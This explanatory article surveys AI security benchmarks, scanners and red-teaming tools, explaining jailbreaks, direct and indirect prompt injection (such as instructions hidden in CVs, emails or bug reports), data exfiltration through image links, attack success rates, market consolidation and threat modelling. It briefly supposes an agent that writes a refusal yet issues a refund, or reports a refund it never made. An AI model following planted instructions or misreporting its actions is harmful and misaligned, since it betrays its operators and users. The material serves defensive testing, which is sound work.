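# AI security benchmarks and testing tools: why there are so many and how to choose among them

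## What AI security benchmarks and tools test, and how they work

AI security benchmarks and testing tools measure how a language model, or an application built on one, behaves under attack. A language model is a program that generates a continuation of a given text, called the prompt. Companies build these models into chatbots, document search and agents, which are systems where the model also takes actions through tools, such as sending email or issuing refunds. To test one of these systems, a person or a program sends it inputs that an attacker might use, records the responses and decides whether the attack succeeded. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes this work alongside conventional penetration testing of the surrounding software and validation of the model's ordinary performance, which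 can reveal that someone has tampered with its training data.

### The attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that it was trained not to produce or that its operator's policy forbids. For example, a user asks for malicious code as part of a scene in a novel, and the model writes working code.

Prompt injection is input that replaces the instructions a system was meant to follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the term to 2022. He explains that the attack works because developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, and the model has no internal boundary between the two. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Programmers brought an older attack, SQL injection, under control by using database software's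 ability to keep commands and data apart. David C thinks it quite possible that language models will never have an equivalent fix.

In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system. For example, a visitor to a shop's chatbot enters text that overrides the shop's instructions and makes the chatbot print its confidential configuration. In an indirect injection, the text arrives inside a document, web page or tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV so that the recruiter's screening software approves the applicant for interview, which requires no access to the software.

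Sources define these terms differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, while Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* treats it as one of the goals, like phishing or data theft, that an attacker can achieve through prompt injection. SC Media reports that OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and had broadened the term by 2025. A tool that lists "prompt injection" among its attacks may therefore send only jailbreaks, so a buyer worried about planted documents has to check the test cases.

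Data leakage, which OWASP calls sensitive information disclosure, occurs when a system reveals confidential data to someone with no right to it, such as when a chatbot gives a customer another customer's phone number on request. Harmful tool use, such as a support agent reading a customer's message and issuing a refund that no policy allows, falls under OWASP's heading of excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Resource exhaustion, which OWASP calls unbounded consumption, does not require clever wording. For example, a script could send a chatbot thousands of long requests overnight, and the operator would pay for the computing time or lose the service.

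OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks puts prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third and unbounded consumption sixth. The order mostly reflects practitioners' votes, which carried 75% of the weight, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Data from 6,639 recorded incidents carried the other 25%. Prompt injection would not have made the list on incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to teams defending against it so hard that few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, though the same figures could also mean that practitioners overrate the risk. The list's scope also matters for testing, because it covers models as components of an application. OWASP covers models that act through tools in a separate list for agents.

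Security, in the narrow sense, concerns what an adversary can make a system do, while safety concerns harm from the system whether or not anyone is attacking it. Jailbreaks belong to both, since they are attacks that usually produce harmful content, and testing tools do not separate the two. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as an exchange intended to draw out behaviour that violates safety constraints or a set policy, which covers both unsafe text and obedience to malicious instructions. Giskard, one of four open-source tools compared in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), had tests for stereotypes and implausible statements as well as for prompt injection and information disclosure. An overall score from such a tool can combine offensive remarks with leaked passwords.

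### Three meanings of "LLM security benchmark"

Researchers and vendors use the phrase "LLM security benchmark" for tests of three things: whether a large language model (LLM) resists attack, how well it does security work, and whether the code it writes is secure. A bank about to open a chatbot to customers needs the first kind, such as the prompt-injection tests in Meta's CyberSecEval suite, which present attacks to the model and measure the share that succeed. A security team that wants a model to summarise incidents would learn little from these tests about the quality of its summaries.

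That team needs tests of security work. CyberMetric, from 2024, has four sets of 80 to 10,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from standards, research papers and books on cybersecurity. Infosecurity Europe's *Top Eight Large Language Models Benchmarks for Cybersecurity Practices* recommends it, with seven others, to readers who want to pick "the best LLM for cybersecurity", and reports that GPT-4o came first among 25 models on all four sets. If the bank chose GPT-4o for its chatbot because of this result, it would have evidence that the model answers questions about cybersecurity well, but none on whether a customer could get account data out of the chatbot.

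The name is just as misleading for tests of secure programming. Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) call *TOSSS* a security benchmark for LLMs. It gives each model a "security score" between 0 and 1, using test cases from a public database of software vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the model sees the same function before and after a security fix and has to pick one version. The score is the share of secure versions it picks. On 500 C and C++ functions, with no mention of security in the prompt, GLM-5 scored 0.878 and Mistral Large 2512 scored 0.480, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test doesn't involve attacking the model, so 0.878 doesn't mean "resists 88% of attacks", though a buyer could easily read it that way. Even for a buyer of coding assistants, the score is indirect evidence, because a model that recognises the safer of two functions may still write the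 less secure one from scratch. Most of the 15 earlier benchmarks that Damie and colleagues review do have the model write code, then use an analysis program to check it for known kinds of flaw.

A suite's name doesn't reliably show what it measures. According to Infosecurity Europe, CyberSecEval 2, the April 2024 edition, tested for insecure code and willingness to help with cyber-attacks, but also measured skill at tasks such as threat detection. Reading a few test cases is a more reliable check. The suite measures resistance if they contain attacks on the model, but not if they contain an analyst's questions or programming tasks.

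### Benchmarks, scanners, frameworks, harnesses and guardrails

Products that help to test resistance also differ in what a user has to supply and what the user gets back.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A target, meaning the model, application or agent under test; the test cases and scoring rule are fixed | A score that the user can compare with other targets' scores |
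| Scanner | A connection to the target and a choice of attack categories from the scanner's library | A report of the weaknesses found |
| Red-teaming framework | A target, plus the tester's own goals, attacks and success criteria | Records of the attacks that the tester built and ran |
| Evaluation harness | A target and any set of test cases, on security or any other subject | Scores and logs for that set |
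| Guardrail | Live inputs and outputs of a system in use | The same text, let through, altered or blocked |

These categories overlap in practice. Brokman and colleagues call all four of the tools they compare scanners "for convenience", but one of them, Microsoft's PyRIT, is a framework by the table above because it gives testers direct access to the instructions of the attacking and judging models and has no formal report format. A scanner can also include a published benchmark among its attacks, and a harness can run one.

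A guardrail is a defence, so it belongs in the system being tested. The fact that a vendor offers one is not evidence of how a system behaves under attack. A tester can run the same attacks with the guardrail on and off, then compare the results to see how much it helps against those attacks.

Official guidance on automated benchmarks exists, with stated limits. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a draft guide to them. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that such evaluations cannot meet every objective and recommends them particularly where time, expertise or money is short. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, excludes adversarial red-team testing. It also excludes evaluations of agents, because these raise further questions about reliability, the software around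 the model and the closed environment in which the test runs.

### How a test runs

Benchmarks, scanners and frameworks share one design. An attack source sends input to a target, an evaluator judges the target's response, and a report collects the judgements. The example target here is a retailer's support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds.

The attack source may hold static attacks, which testers prepare in advance and send unchanged to every target. Alternatively, a second language model, called the attacker model, may write the attacks during the test. It may be given a description of the target. For example, if the description says that the agent handles refunds, the attacker model can write attacks about refunds, which a general library may lack. Some tools let the attacker model continue a conversation over several turns and base each message on the target's last reply.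 An attack that changes in response to the target and its defences is called an adaptive attack. Not every model-generated attack is adaptive, since an attacker model can also write a single message and never see the reply.

The tester next chooses whether to send the attacks straight to the underlying model or to the whole application, with its instructions, filters and tools. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testing the whole application, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, because results for the model alone don't reflect the protections around it. Those results also miss the application's weak points. To test the support agent for indirect injection, the tester has to put the attack text where an attacker would, inside a customer's ticket or an attached file, and may have to build a special entry point to do so.

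A chatbot's response is text, while an agent's response also includes the record of which tools it called, with what arguments, and what changed as a result. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the OWASP AI Exchange recommends running the test several times and, for agents, reporting rates instead of a single pass or fail.

The evaluator then decides whether the attack succeeded. Evaluators come in three types:

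- A rule-based evaluator searches the response for a pattern, such as a phrase of refusal or a string of digits. It is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it only registers what its author foresaw. The OWASP AI Exchange pairs a request for someone's phone number with a search for any series of digits; on the support agent, an order number would set off the same rule.
- A model-based evaluator is another language model, which reads the attack and the response and applies written criteria. It can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words, at a higher cost.
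- A state-checking evaluator examines what happened in the system. For a ticket with hidden text that asks for a database password, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests checking whether the agent called the password tool and then any tool that sends data outside.

State checks are the natural choice for harmful tool use because an evaluator that reads only the agent's text can misjudge what the agent did. An agent can write a refusal and issue the refund anyway, or announce a refund that it never made.

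The report may be a single number, or it may list every attack with the response and the verdict. The full list lets a reader check the verdicts, which matters because evaluators of every type make mistakes.

### The attack success rate

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attack attempts that the evaluator counts as successful. Erez and colleagues give the standard formula:

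ASR = (1/N) Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

N is the number of attempts, and xᵢ is the input in attempt i. M is the target, and M(xᵢ) is its response, which should include the tool calls if the target is an agent. The evaluator E takes the input and the response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The sum Σ counts the successful attacks over all N attempts, and dividing by N gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

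Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts on the support agent: 12 jailbreaks in the chat window and 8 tickets with planted instructions. The evaluator returns 1 for one of the jailbreaks and four of the tickets. The sum is 5, so the ASR is 5/20, or 25%. The retailer would learn more from separate rates, which are about 8% for the jailbreaks (1 of 12) and 50% for the tickets (4 of 8). The combined rate depends on the mix of attacks as well as on the agent. With 8 jailbreaks and 12 tickets at the same two rates, it would have been about 33%.

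The ASR also depends on the evaluator. If the one successful jailbreak was actually a refusal that contained a forbidden phrase, a more careful evaluator would return 0 for it, and the ASR would fall to 20% with no change in the agent or the attacks. Erez and colleagues therefore write the rate as ASR(E).

Attack success rate (ASR) gives every successful attack the same weight, whether the agent used a rude word or paid out a thousand dollars, so testers have to judge severity separately. It also leaves out harmless requests, so an agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero even though it is useless. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends putting harmless requests through the same test to see how many the defences block by mistake.

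## Why there are so many tools, and why their number causes confusion

A retailer that wants to test its support agent can choose from about two hundred published safety benchmarks and dozens of scanners, frameworks and paid services. Nobody keeps an official count. Researchers who catalogue benchmarks and websites that list products give different figures because they include different things.

### How many there are

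In April 2026, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018. Only 7 are in its "popular" tier, meaning that the field treats them as standard or cites them heavily. The catalogue lists 165 as English-only, so a company whose chatbot serves customers in other languages has few to choose from.

The catalogue also marks the code repositories of 137 benchmarks as stale, but doesn't define the word. A repository with no recent changes may be finished, but it may also contain attacks that developers have since trained their models to refuse, or code that no longer runs with current software.

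The number of new benchmarks per year rose by 307% in 2023, to a peak of 57. Solanke connects the rise with the release of GPT-4 that year. The number of new benchmarks then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025, so the total is still growing, but more slowly. Solanke takes the decline as a sign that researchers are moving from building benchmarks to curating them. Some of the newest benchmarks may also be missing from the catalogue because they have had less time to attract attention.

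The catalogue behind these figures is a single-author preprint, released before peer review. It also covers safety broadly. Its entries include SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, and a benchmark of financial analysis, neither of which involves an attacker. Fewer than 195 of the benchmarks it lists therefore test resistance to attack. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, a similar total for a similarly broad subject.

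Counts of products vary more. CyberSecTools, an online directory, listed 43 AI red-teaming tools in June 2026, 3 free and 40 commercial. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compared 16 tools on 9 November, 10 open source and 6 commercial. The shorter list has more than three times as many free tools, so these totals depend heavily on what each site includes. Neither directory names its operator beside its list, and Agent Security Index has a page for vendors.

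*About this Map & Methodology*, from the AI security vendor Prompt Security, gives a much larger figure of 294 companies in 14 categories as of 8 June 2026. The map covers defences and other products as well as testing, and includes companies that have since been sold, so the figure doesn't indicate how many testing tools there are. Each directory gives a count for only one date, so none can show how fast the market is growing.

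### Why researchers and companies keep building them

The best-supported cause is the arrival of new kinds of system to attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) compares 11 benchmarks for agents and finds that the newer ones target features that a plain chatbot lacks. InjecAgent tests indirect prompt injection through an agent's tools. AgentDojo also gives the agent ordinary work to do, so that testers can measure whether it stays useful under attack. More recently, TAMAS tests attacks on groups of agents that work together, and AgentLAB tests adaptive attacks over long sequences of actions. A set of jailbreak prompts could not replace any of these benchmarks because it can't show, for example, whether one compromised agent will pass a planted instruction to another.

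Research on attacks has moved in the same direction. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks in 932 security papers by the attacker's goal. Attacks that take control of a system or its tools rose from 5% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 16% in the first half of 2026, while attacks that only get a model to produce forbidden output fell from 92% to 74%.

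There is also good evidence that the field has no agreed standard. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and finds that they use different environments, metrics, threat models and evaluators. Several popular subjects, including privacy and the safety of multi-agent systems, have six to nine benchmarks each. The review also compares how four of the benchmarks rank twelve models, using Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement among them. The result was 0.10 (p = 0.94), no better than chance. A buyer who picked the safest model on one of these benchmarks could find it near the bottom of another. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since a model can resist one kind of attack and fail against another.

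The lack of a standard plausibly leads to more benchmarks, though this is an inference. A researcher who can't rely on a shared test has a reason to write a new one, and NIST's draft guide of January 2026 came well after the peak in new releases.

Academic credit is another likely cause, but the evidence for it is weak. Solanke reports that AdvBench, a set of harmful requests from 2023, has more than 2,600 citations even though its paper is still a preprint. This suggests that a benchmark can make its authors widely known, but many of those citations are probably for the jailbreak method introduced in the same paper, which is one of the most studied. Most new benchmarks don't bring such recognition, since only 7 of the 195 count as popular. Researchers may still hope for it, but citation counts don't show why they built a benchmark.

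There is evidence that some vendors use free tools as marketing. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes the free version of Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, as the company's main way of winning customers. Developers can install it in minutes and run red-teaming tests up to a monthly limit, and some of their employers later pay for more. Giskard similarly offers an open-source library alongside a commercial platform. A company with this business model has a reason to publish a free scanner even if good ones already exist. We can only infer how much of the market this explains.

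### One name for several measurements

A large choice of tests would be easier to handle if their results were comparable. Solanke examined the metrics as well as the benchmarks and found that researchers often give the same name, or nearly the same name, to different measurements. The paper calls these cases metric collisions. Three of the families that it rates as most misleading matter to anyone who reads a security report:

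| Metric | What different benchmarks measure | What a high number can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | The share of jailbreaks that succeed; success after merging attacks that use the same strategy; the severity of successful attacks; the fall in vulnerability after adding a defence | A weak target, or an effective defence |
| Safety score | In NESSiE, whether the model keeps forbidden information to itself; in CASTLE, whether answers are safe for a particular student; in MedSafetyBench, a weighted score for medical safety | Good performance on one of three unrelated tasks |
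| Refusal or compliance rate | In SafetyPrompts, refusal of harmful requests; in OR-Bench, refusal of harmless ones; in T3, declining to answer when the evidence is uncertain; in MedSafetyBench, compliance with professional ethics | Caution where it is needed, or a model that turns away ordinary customers |

Suppose a tester tries ten attack strategies on the support agent, with ten attempts each. Twelve of the 100 attempts succeed, spread across eight strategies. The attack success rate is 12% if the tester counts attempts and 80% if the tester counts strategies. The retailer then adds a guardrail, and only three attempts succeed. A vendor could report this as a 75% reduction in vulnerability. A reader who saw these three figures in separate reports, each under a heading about attack success, might think they described three very different agents.

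Refusal rates are even easier to misread, because the best score can be 0% or 100%, depending on the benchmark. A model that refuses every request scores 100% on both the SafetyPrompts measure, where that is a perfect result, and the OR-Bench measure, where it is the worst possible one.

Solanke's evidence consists of examples, and he or she acknowledges that a systematic count of repeated labels would strengthen the case, so the paper doesn't show how common these collisions are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, which uses statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when two attack success rates are comparable. They argue that many published claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on rates that measure different things or measure them badly.

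### Several names for one attack

Attacks often have the reverse problem, with one method appearing under many names. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which comes from the same 2023 paper as AdvBench, automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names across 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another method of generating jailbreaks, under 11 names across 259 papers. They counted every distinct way of writing a name, so some of the 29 may be abbreviations or spellings that a specialist would recognise at once.

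The figures come from a wider audit of what benchmarks cover. Iyer and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from the papers, then merged duplicates to get 2,521 distinct attacks. Much of the reduction came from several papers mentioning the same attack, so it doesn't measure how often names vary. Still, the merging required more than 50 groups of aliases, which the researchers compiled by hand. All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and they took the papers from a database that Promptfoo maintains. Neither connection gives them an obvious reason to exaggerate the number of names for GCG, but the choice of papers affects the totals.

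This makes the number of attacks in a product's brochure almost meaningless to a buyer. Two scanners that each list 50 attacks might share most of them under different names, or one might count minor variants separately. Even a single product can have several totals. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that has agreed to buy the testing platform Dreadnode, advertises more than 100 known attack strategies for it. Six days after CrowdStrike's announcement, Agent Security Index listed the same platform with "70+ attack strategies" and "600+ transforms", which are ways of altering an attack. If every strategy worked with every transform, multiplying those two figures would give yet another total, 42,000 attacks. The retailer could not learn from any of these totals whether the platform can put an attack inside a customer's ticket.

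### Rankings by sellers

Buyers who can't compare products by their numbers may turn to published rankings, some of which come from vendors. Qodex's *10 LLM Security Tools* puts Qodex's own product first. The article openly states that the product tests the programming interface in front of a language model for faults such as letting one user read another's chat history, and that it doesn't attack the model or filter prompts. Such testing is useful, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to test for jailbreaks.

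The other entries include guardrails, the scanner garak, OWASP's checklist of risks and a project that has shut down. They do different jobs, so their order on the list means little. The article partly makes up for this with a table that sorts the products by purpose.

The word "independent" needs checking too. In June 2026 Adversa AI announced the "First Independent AI Agent Security Rating" in *AIRQ* (2026), which covers more than 100 agents. The company sells red teaming and protection for agents, so it stands to gain if companies worry about agents' security. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* calls the method vendor-neutral and names contributors and reviewers from OWASP and other industry bodies. The company has also published every weight and rule in the scoring system, so readers can check how a score follows from them. But it still chose what to publish and how to promote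 it.

Independent comparisons are harder to produce because they depend on vendors' cooperation. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* identifies 13 security tools, 9 of them closed-source, but tests only 7 because owners of proprietary products did not take part. Buyers therefore can't infer how well a product would have done from its absence in an independent comparison.

### New owners and abandoned projects

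Buyers also have to consider whether a tool's owner might soon change. Since November 2025, takeovers have been announced for three of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compares: SPLX, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode. Promptfoo, which has the most GitHub stars of the ten open-source tools in the comparison, also has a new owner.

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported the agreement the same day. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and promised to continue the open-source project. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI and keeps its MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. OpenAI has kept its promise so far, since Agent Security Index records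 a new release on 25 October, more than seven months after the announcement.

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which is a conflict of interest because the tool can compare OpenAI's models with those from Anthropic, Google and other developers. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo's website lists teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. OpenAI's ownership doesn't show that the results favour its models. Users can inspect the open-source code, and a company choosing between OpenAI and a competitor could repeat the most important tests with a tool from another supplier.

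The deals for SPLX and Dreadnode create a different conflict, because the buyers sell defences. Zscaler, a cloud security company, announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025) reported. SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* reports that SPLX already offered guardrails alongside automated red teaming.

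CrowdStrike announced exactly a year later, on 3 November 2026, that it had agreed to buy Dreadnode. It had already agreed in September 2025 to buy Pangea, whose products block malicious prompts, according to TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike to Buy Pangea, Targets Complete AI Lifecycle Protection* (2025). The Dreadnode deal had not closed by 9 November. It is expected to close in CrowdStrike's fourth fiscal quarter, which ends on 31 January 2027, according to RTTNews' *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust* (2026). CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, but the Wall Street Journal put it at about $95 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

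CrowdStrike says Dreadnode's findings will go to Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting systems in use, as recommended policies. A customer could then fix a weakness soon after finding it. The arrangement also gives CrowdStrike an incentive to focus on weaknesses Falcon Guardian can fix more than on attacks that get past it. This is an inference from the company's interests, and there is no evidence yet of how it will behave. CrowdStrike also plans to use Dreadnode's testing data to improve its own SafeMind models. Because test results describe a customer's weaknesses, customers have reason to ask whether theirs will be included.

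A project can also end after a change of owner. LLM Guard was a popular open-source guardrail from a company called Protect AI. Ben (2026), in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, reports that Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, that development slowed, and that the code repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. Qodex gives the same date. Qodex and Ben's company, Grepture, both sell products to people who need security tools, and Grepture offers a direct replacement for LLM Guard. Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, also reports that the repository is closed, and cites Protect AI's statement that it no longer maintains the project or its models. The last release was in May 2025, more than a year before the closure. Ben blames a shift in priorities after the acquisition, which fits the timing but is his interpretation.

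LLM Guard still installs normally, so a team that follows an old recommendation may not notice a problem. But as Ben points out, nobody will fix new security flaws in it or retrain its models to recognise new attacks. A neglected testing tool has a similar weakness, because it keeps sending old attacks and gives a good result to any target that resists them. Two of the ten open-source tools in Agent Security Index's comparison show little recent activity. As of November 2026, promptmap was last changed in December 2025 and FuzzyAI in February 2026.

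An open licence gives users some protection, because other developers can copy the code and continue the work. This has already happened with LLM Guard. The PyPI package *llm guardrails maintained* builds on its code, adding a new scanner and support for newer versions of Python. Anyone who wants to rely on the package would have to find out who maintains it and whether they are likely to continue. If the new owner of a closed commercial service withdraws it, customers keep only the reports and test cases they have exported.

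## Turning an organisation's risks into statements that can be tested

Buyers who can't rely on a brochure's attack count or a published ranking need a threat model to choose tests. This is a statement of who might attack a system, through which entry point, with what access and to what end. An organisation should write it before looking at any product, because otherwise its team tends to test whatever the product can test. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) similarly places planning, reconnaissance and mapping of the attack surface before the first attack.

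### Listing the systems

The work starts with a list of the organisation's AI systems, including any that came inside purchased software. For each one, the team records what data it can read, what actions it can take, whose text reaches it and who controls the model. Suppose the retailer has three more systems besides its support agent, all running on the same model:

| | Public chatbot | Document-search assistant | Coding agent |
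|---|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | Public product pages and prices | Internal documents, including personnel files | Source code, and passwords on the developer's machine |
| Actions it can take | Replies only | Replies only | Edits files, runs commands, connects to the internet |
| Whose text reaches it | Anyone's | Employees', and that of outsiders whose emails are in the index | Developers', and that of strangers who report bugs in the retailer's public code |
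| Who controls the model | An outside supplier | The same supplier | The same supplier |

The third row is easy to fill in too narrowly. Only employees type questions into the document-search assistant, but an outsider's email reaches the model whenever the search retrieves it.

The last row affects which risks the retailer can deal with on its own. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a company that uses a hosted model is still responsible for its own application, prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and output handling. A company that runs a model on its own machines must also protect the model from tampering, and one that trains a model must protect the training data. The retailer can't inspect its supplier's training process for poisoned data, but it can ask for evidence, accept the risk or choose another supplier. One product may use several models from different sources,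 so OWASP advises recording responsibilities for each component separately.

### Attackers, outcomes and ranking

The team next names plausible attackers and what each could gain. OWASP's example is software that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph. A patient normally has no reason to fool it, but one who wants compensation from a restaurant might fake a rash. The retailer's chatbot is likely to be attacked by customers who want a discount and people who want an embarrassing screenshot. An employee might use the document-search assistant to look up colleagues' salaries. The coding agent could attract criminals who steal passwords, and they could reach it by reporting a bug, which doesn't require an account with the retailer.

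The organisation also has to name the outcomes it cannot accept, which depend on its business. The OWASP AI Exchange mentions a car dealership whose chatbot must not quote prices, which a general collection of jailbreaks would probably not test. Some standard "harms" may not matter much. OWASP asks whether it is a problem if a user deliberately gets an offensive reply, or gets information that many other chatbots would give. Some companies would not mind, while others would worry about their name appearing above the reply. A manager responsible for the business should make this decision, because testers can't work out from the software which losses the company would tolerate.

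The team then ranks the risks by likelihood and harm. OWASP lists factors that affect likelihood, including the attacker's access, skills, budget and motive, the chance of getting caught, the number of potential attackers and records of past incidents. Thousands of anonymous visitors can try to get a false promise from the chatbot at no risk, so attempts are likely, but each would probably cost the company little. Fewer people can reach the personnel files, and the company may be able to identify them from the system's logs, but a leak would do more harm. Most organisations have too little data for exact probabilities, so rough levels such as low, medium and high avoid false precision. The team should keep an unlikely risk on the list if the company could not recover from the outcome.

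Some risks turn out not to apply. An attacker who wants to steal data by planting instructions needs three things, which OWASP calls the lethal trifecta: a way to get text into the system, a system with access to sensitive data, and a way for that system to send the data out. The chatbot reads only public data, so this risk doesn't apply to it. The coding agent has all three. The document-search assistant can't send email, but it may still have a way to send data out. OWASP points out that a manipulated model can put stolen data into the address of an image in its reply, and the user's browser sends the data to the attacker's server when it loads the image. The retailer has to check whether the assistant's replies can display outside images before ruling out this risk.

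An organisation can also remove some of the risks that do apply instead of measuring them. If the assistant doesn't need to show outside images, the retailer can turn them off, which takes less work than measuring how often an attack through them succeeds. The retailer would then need only a quick check that the setting works.

### Writing a test statement

"The chatbot might leak data" is a reasonable worry, but two testers could interpret it differently and get opposite results. A test statement describes one risk precisely enough for a test to show whether it occurred. It names the attacker, the entry point, the forbidden outcome and how the tester will observe it:

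*[Attacker], using [entry point], causes [forbidden outcome]. The tester observes this in [record or check].*

The retailer might begin with one vague worry about each system and rewrite it in this form:

- **Public chatbot.** "It could embarrass us" becomes: *An anonymous visitor, typing in the chat window for up to 20 messages, gets the chatbot to promise a price or refund that the retailer does not offer. The tester compares every promise in the replies with the price list and refund policy.*
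- **Document-search assistant.** "It could leak confidential data" becomes: *An employee outside the personnel department, asking questions in the search box, causes the system to retrieve a passage from a file that only the department may read. The tester inspects the retrieved passages before they reach the model.*
- **Coding agent.** "It is vulnerable to prompt injection" becomes: *A stranger plants instructions in a public bug report, and the agent, when a developer asks it to fix the bug, sends a password outside the company. The tester puts a fake password on the test machine and looks for it in the record of outgoing connections.*

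Each detail affects the test. The chatbot statement allows 20 messages because, as the OWASP AI Exchange warns, a system that resists an attack in the first message may fail at the tenth or later. A test that sends only one message per conversation would miss this.

The document-search test does not need the model. It checks whether the retrieved passages are within the employee's permissions, so nobody has to interpret the wording of a reply. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a version in which the tester gives one group access to a document, indexes it in the normal way, and runs the same query as a member of the group and as an outsider. The member must retrieve at least one passage from the document. Otherwise, the outsider's empty result could mean that the query was poor or that the document was never indexed. The system fails if the outsider retrieves any passage from the document, even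 if the model then declines to use that passage.

In the coding-agent test, searching for the exact fake password would miss a disguised copy, such as one with its characters reordered. The tester should also check for connections to any address the task did not require. Before the test, the team should decide how many attempts to make and how many successful attacks to tolerate, so that nobody adjusts the limit to fit the result.

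One worry may lead to several statements. An outsider could also get personnel data from the document-search assistant by planting instructions in an email. This needs a separate test because the attacker and entry point are different.

All three systems use the same model, so a benchmark run directly on that model would give all three the same score. But none of the three tests could replace another, because the chatbot has no passwords to steal, and a false promise about refunds from the coding agent would reach only a developer. Even a jailbreak that works on all three could have consequences ranging from a rude reply on the public website to a command run on a developer's machine. OWASP also warns that a small change to a model, prompt, data source or tool can make earlier results invalid. The team should therefore record the versions of these components with each result and repeat the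 tests when any of them changes.

### How the threat model determines the design of a test

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls the threat model the core design feature of a red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as attackers. It compares the exercise to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it is worried about someone talking an employee into opening the vault, it gives them personnel files, and lockpicks might only make the employees suspicious. A bank that tests for the wrong threat can get a false sense of security, because someone may still trick an employee into opening a vault that resists burglars.

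An AI system's threat model determines which tests are in scope and which responses count as harmful. CSET gives two examples. In the first, a company assistant can read and send email and has access to private data. Attackers who know something about the system hide instructions in messages, and the harm occurs when the assistant sends them the company's data. In the second, which has no attacker, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to ordinary users, who may then face penalties in court. Testers would need to plant text in an email and check what the assistant sent in the first case, and recognise bad legal advice in the second.

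The attacker in the case of the retailer's coding agent is a stranger, so the testers should be able to post bug reports but not log in to the developer's machine. Their software must be able to place text in a bug report, and their evaluator must read network records. If a real attacker could see what the agent did and try again, the testers also need adaptive attacks.

CSET argues that testing tools have built-in threat models too. It examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a target. Garak is convenient to run but focuses on prompt injection. Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, can fit many more threat models, but testers have to supply their own data and write code for custom tests. A team without programmers may therefore be limited to testing for the threats that a tool's developers had in mind. More than half of the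 tools used AI models to judge responses, and CSET found none with explicit support for human judges, which is a problem if only a lawyer can recognise the forbidden outcome. CSET found the tools through contacts in the red-teaming community, so these proportions may not hold for the whole market.

Researchers have also worked with threat models that didn't match real systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) anonymously surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about who could reach their models and data. It compared their answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks, such as poisoning (altering a model's training data) and model stealing (copying a model by sending it many queries). All six attacks were relevant in practice, but research often assumed that attackers had more access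 than was realistic. For example, poisoning studies assumed control over too large a share of the training data, and model stealing studies assumed an impractical number of queries.

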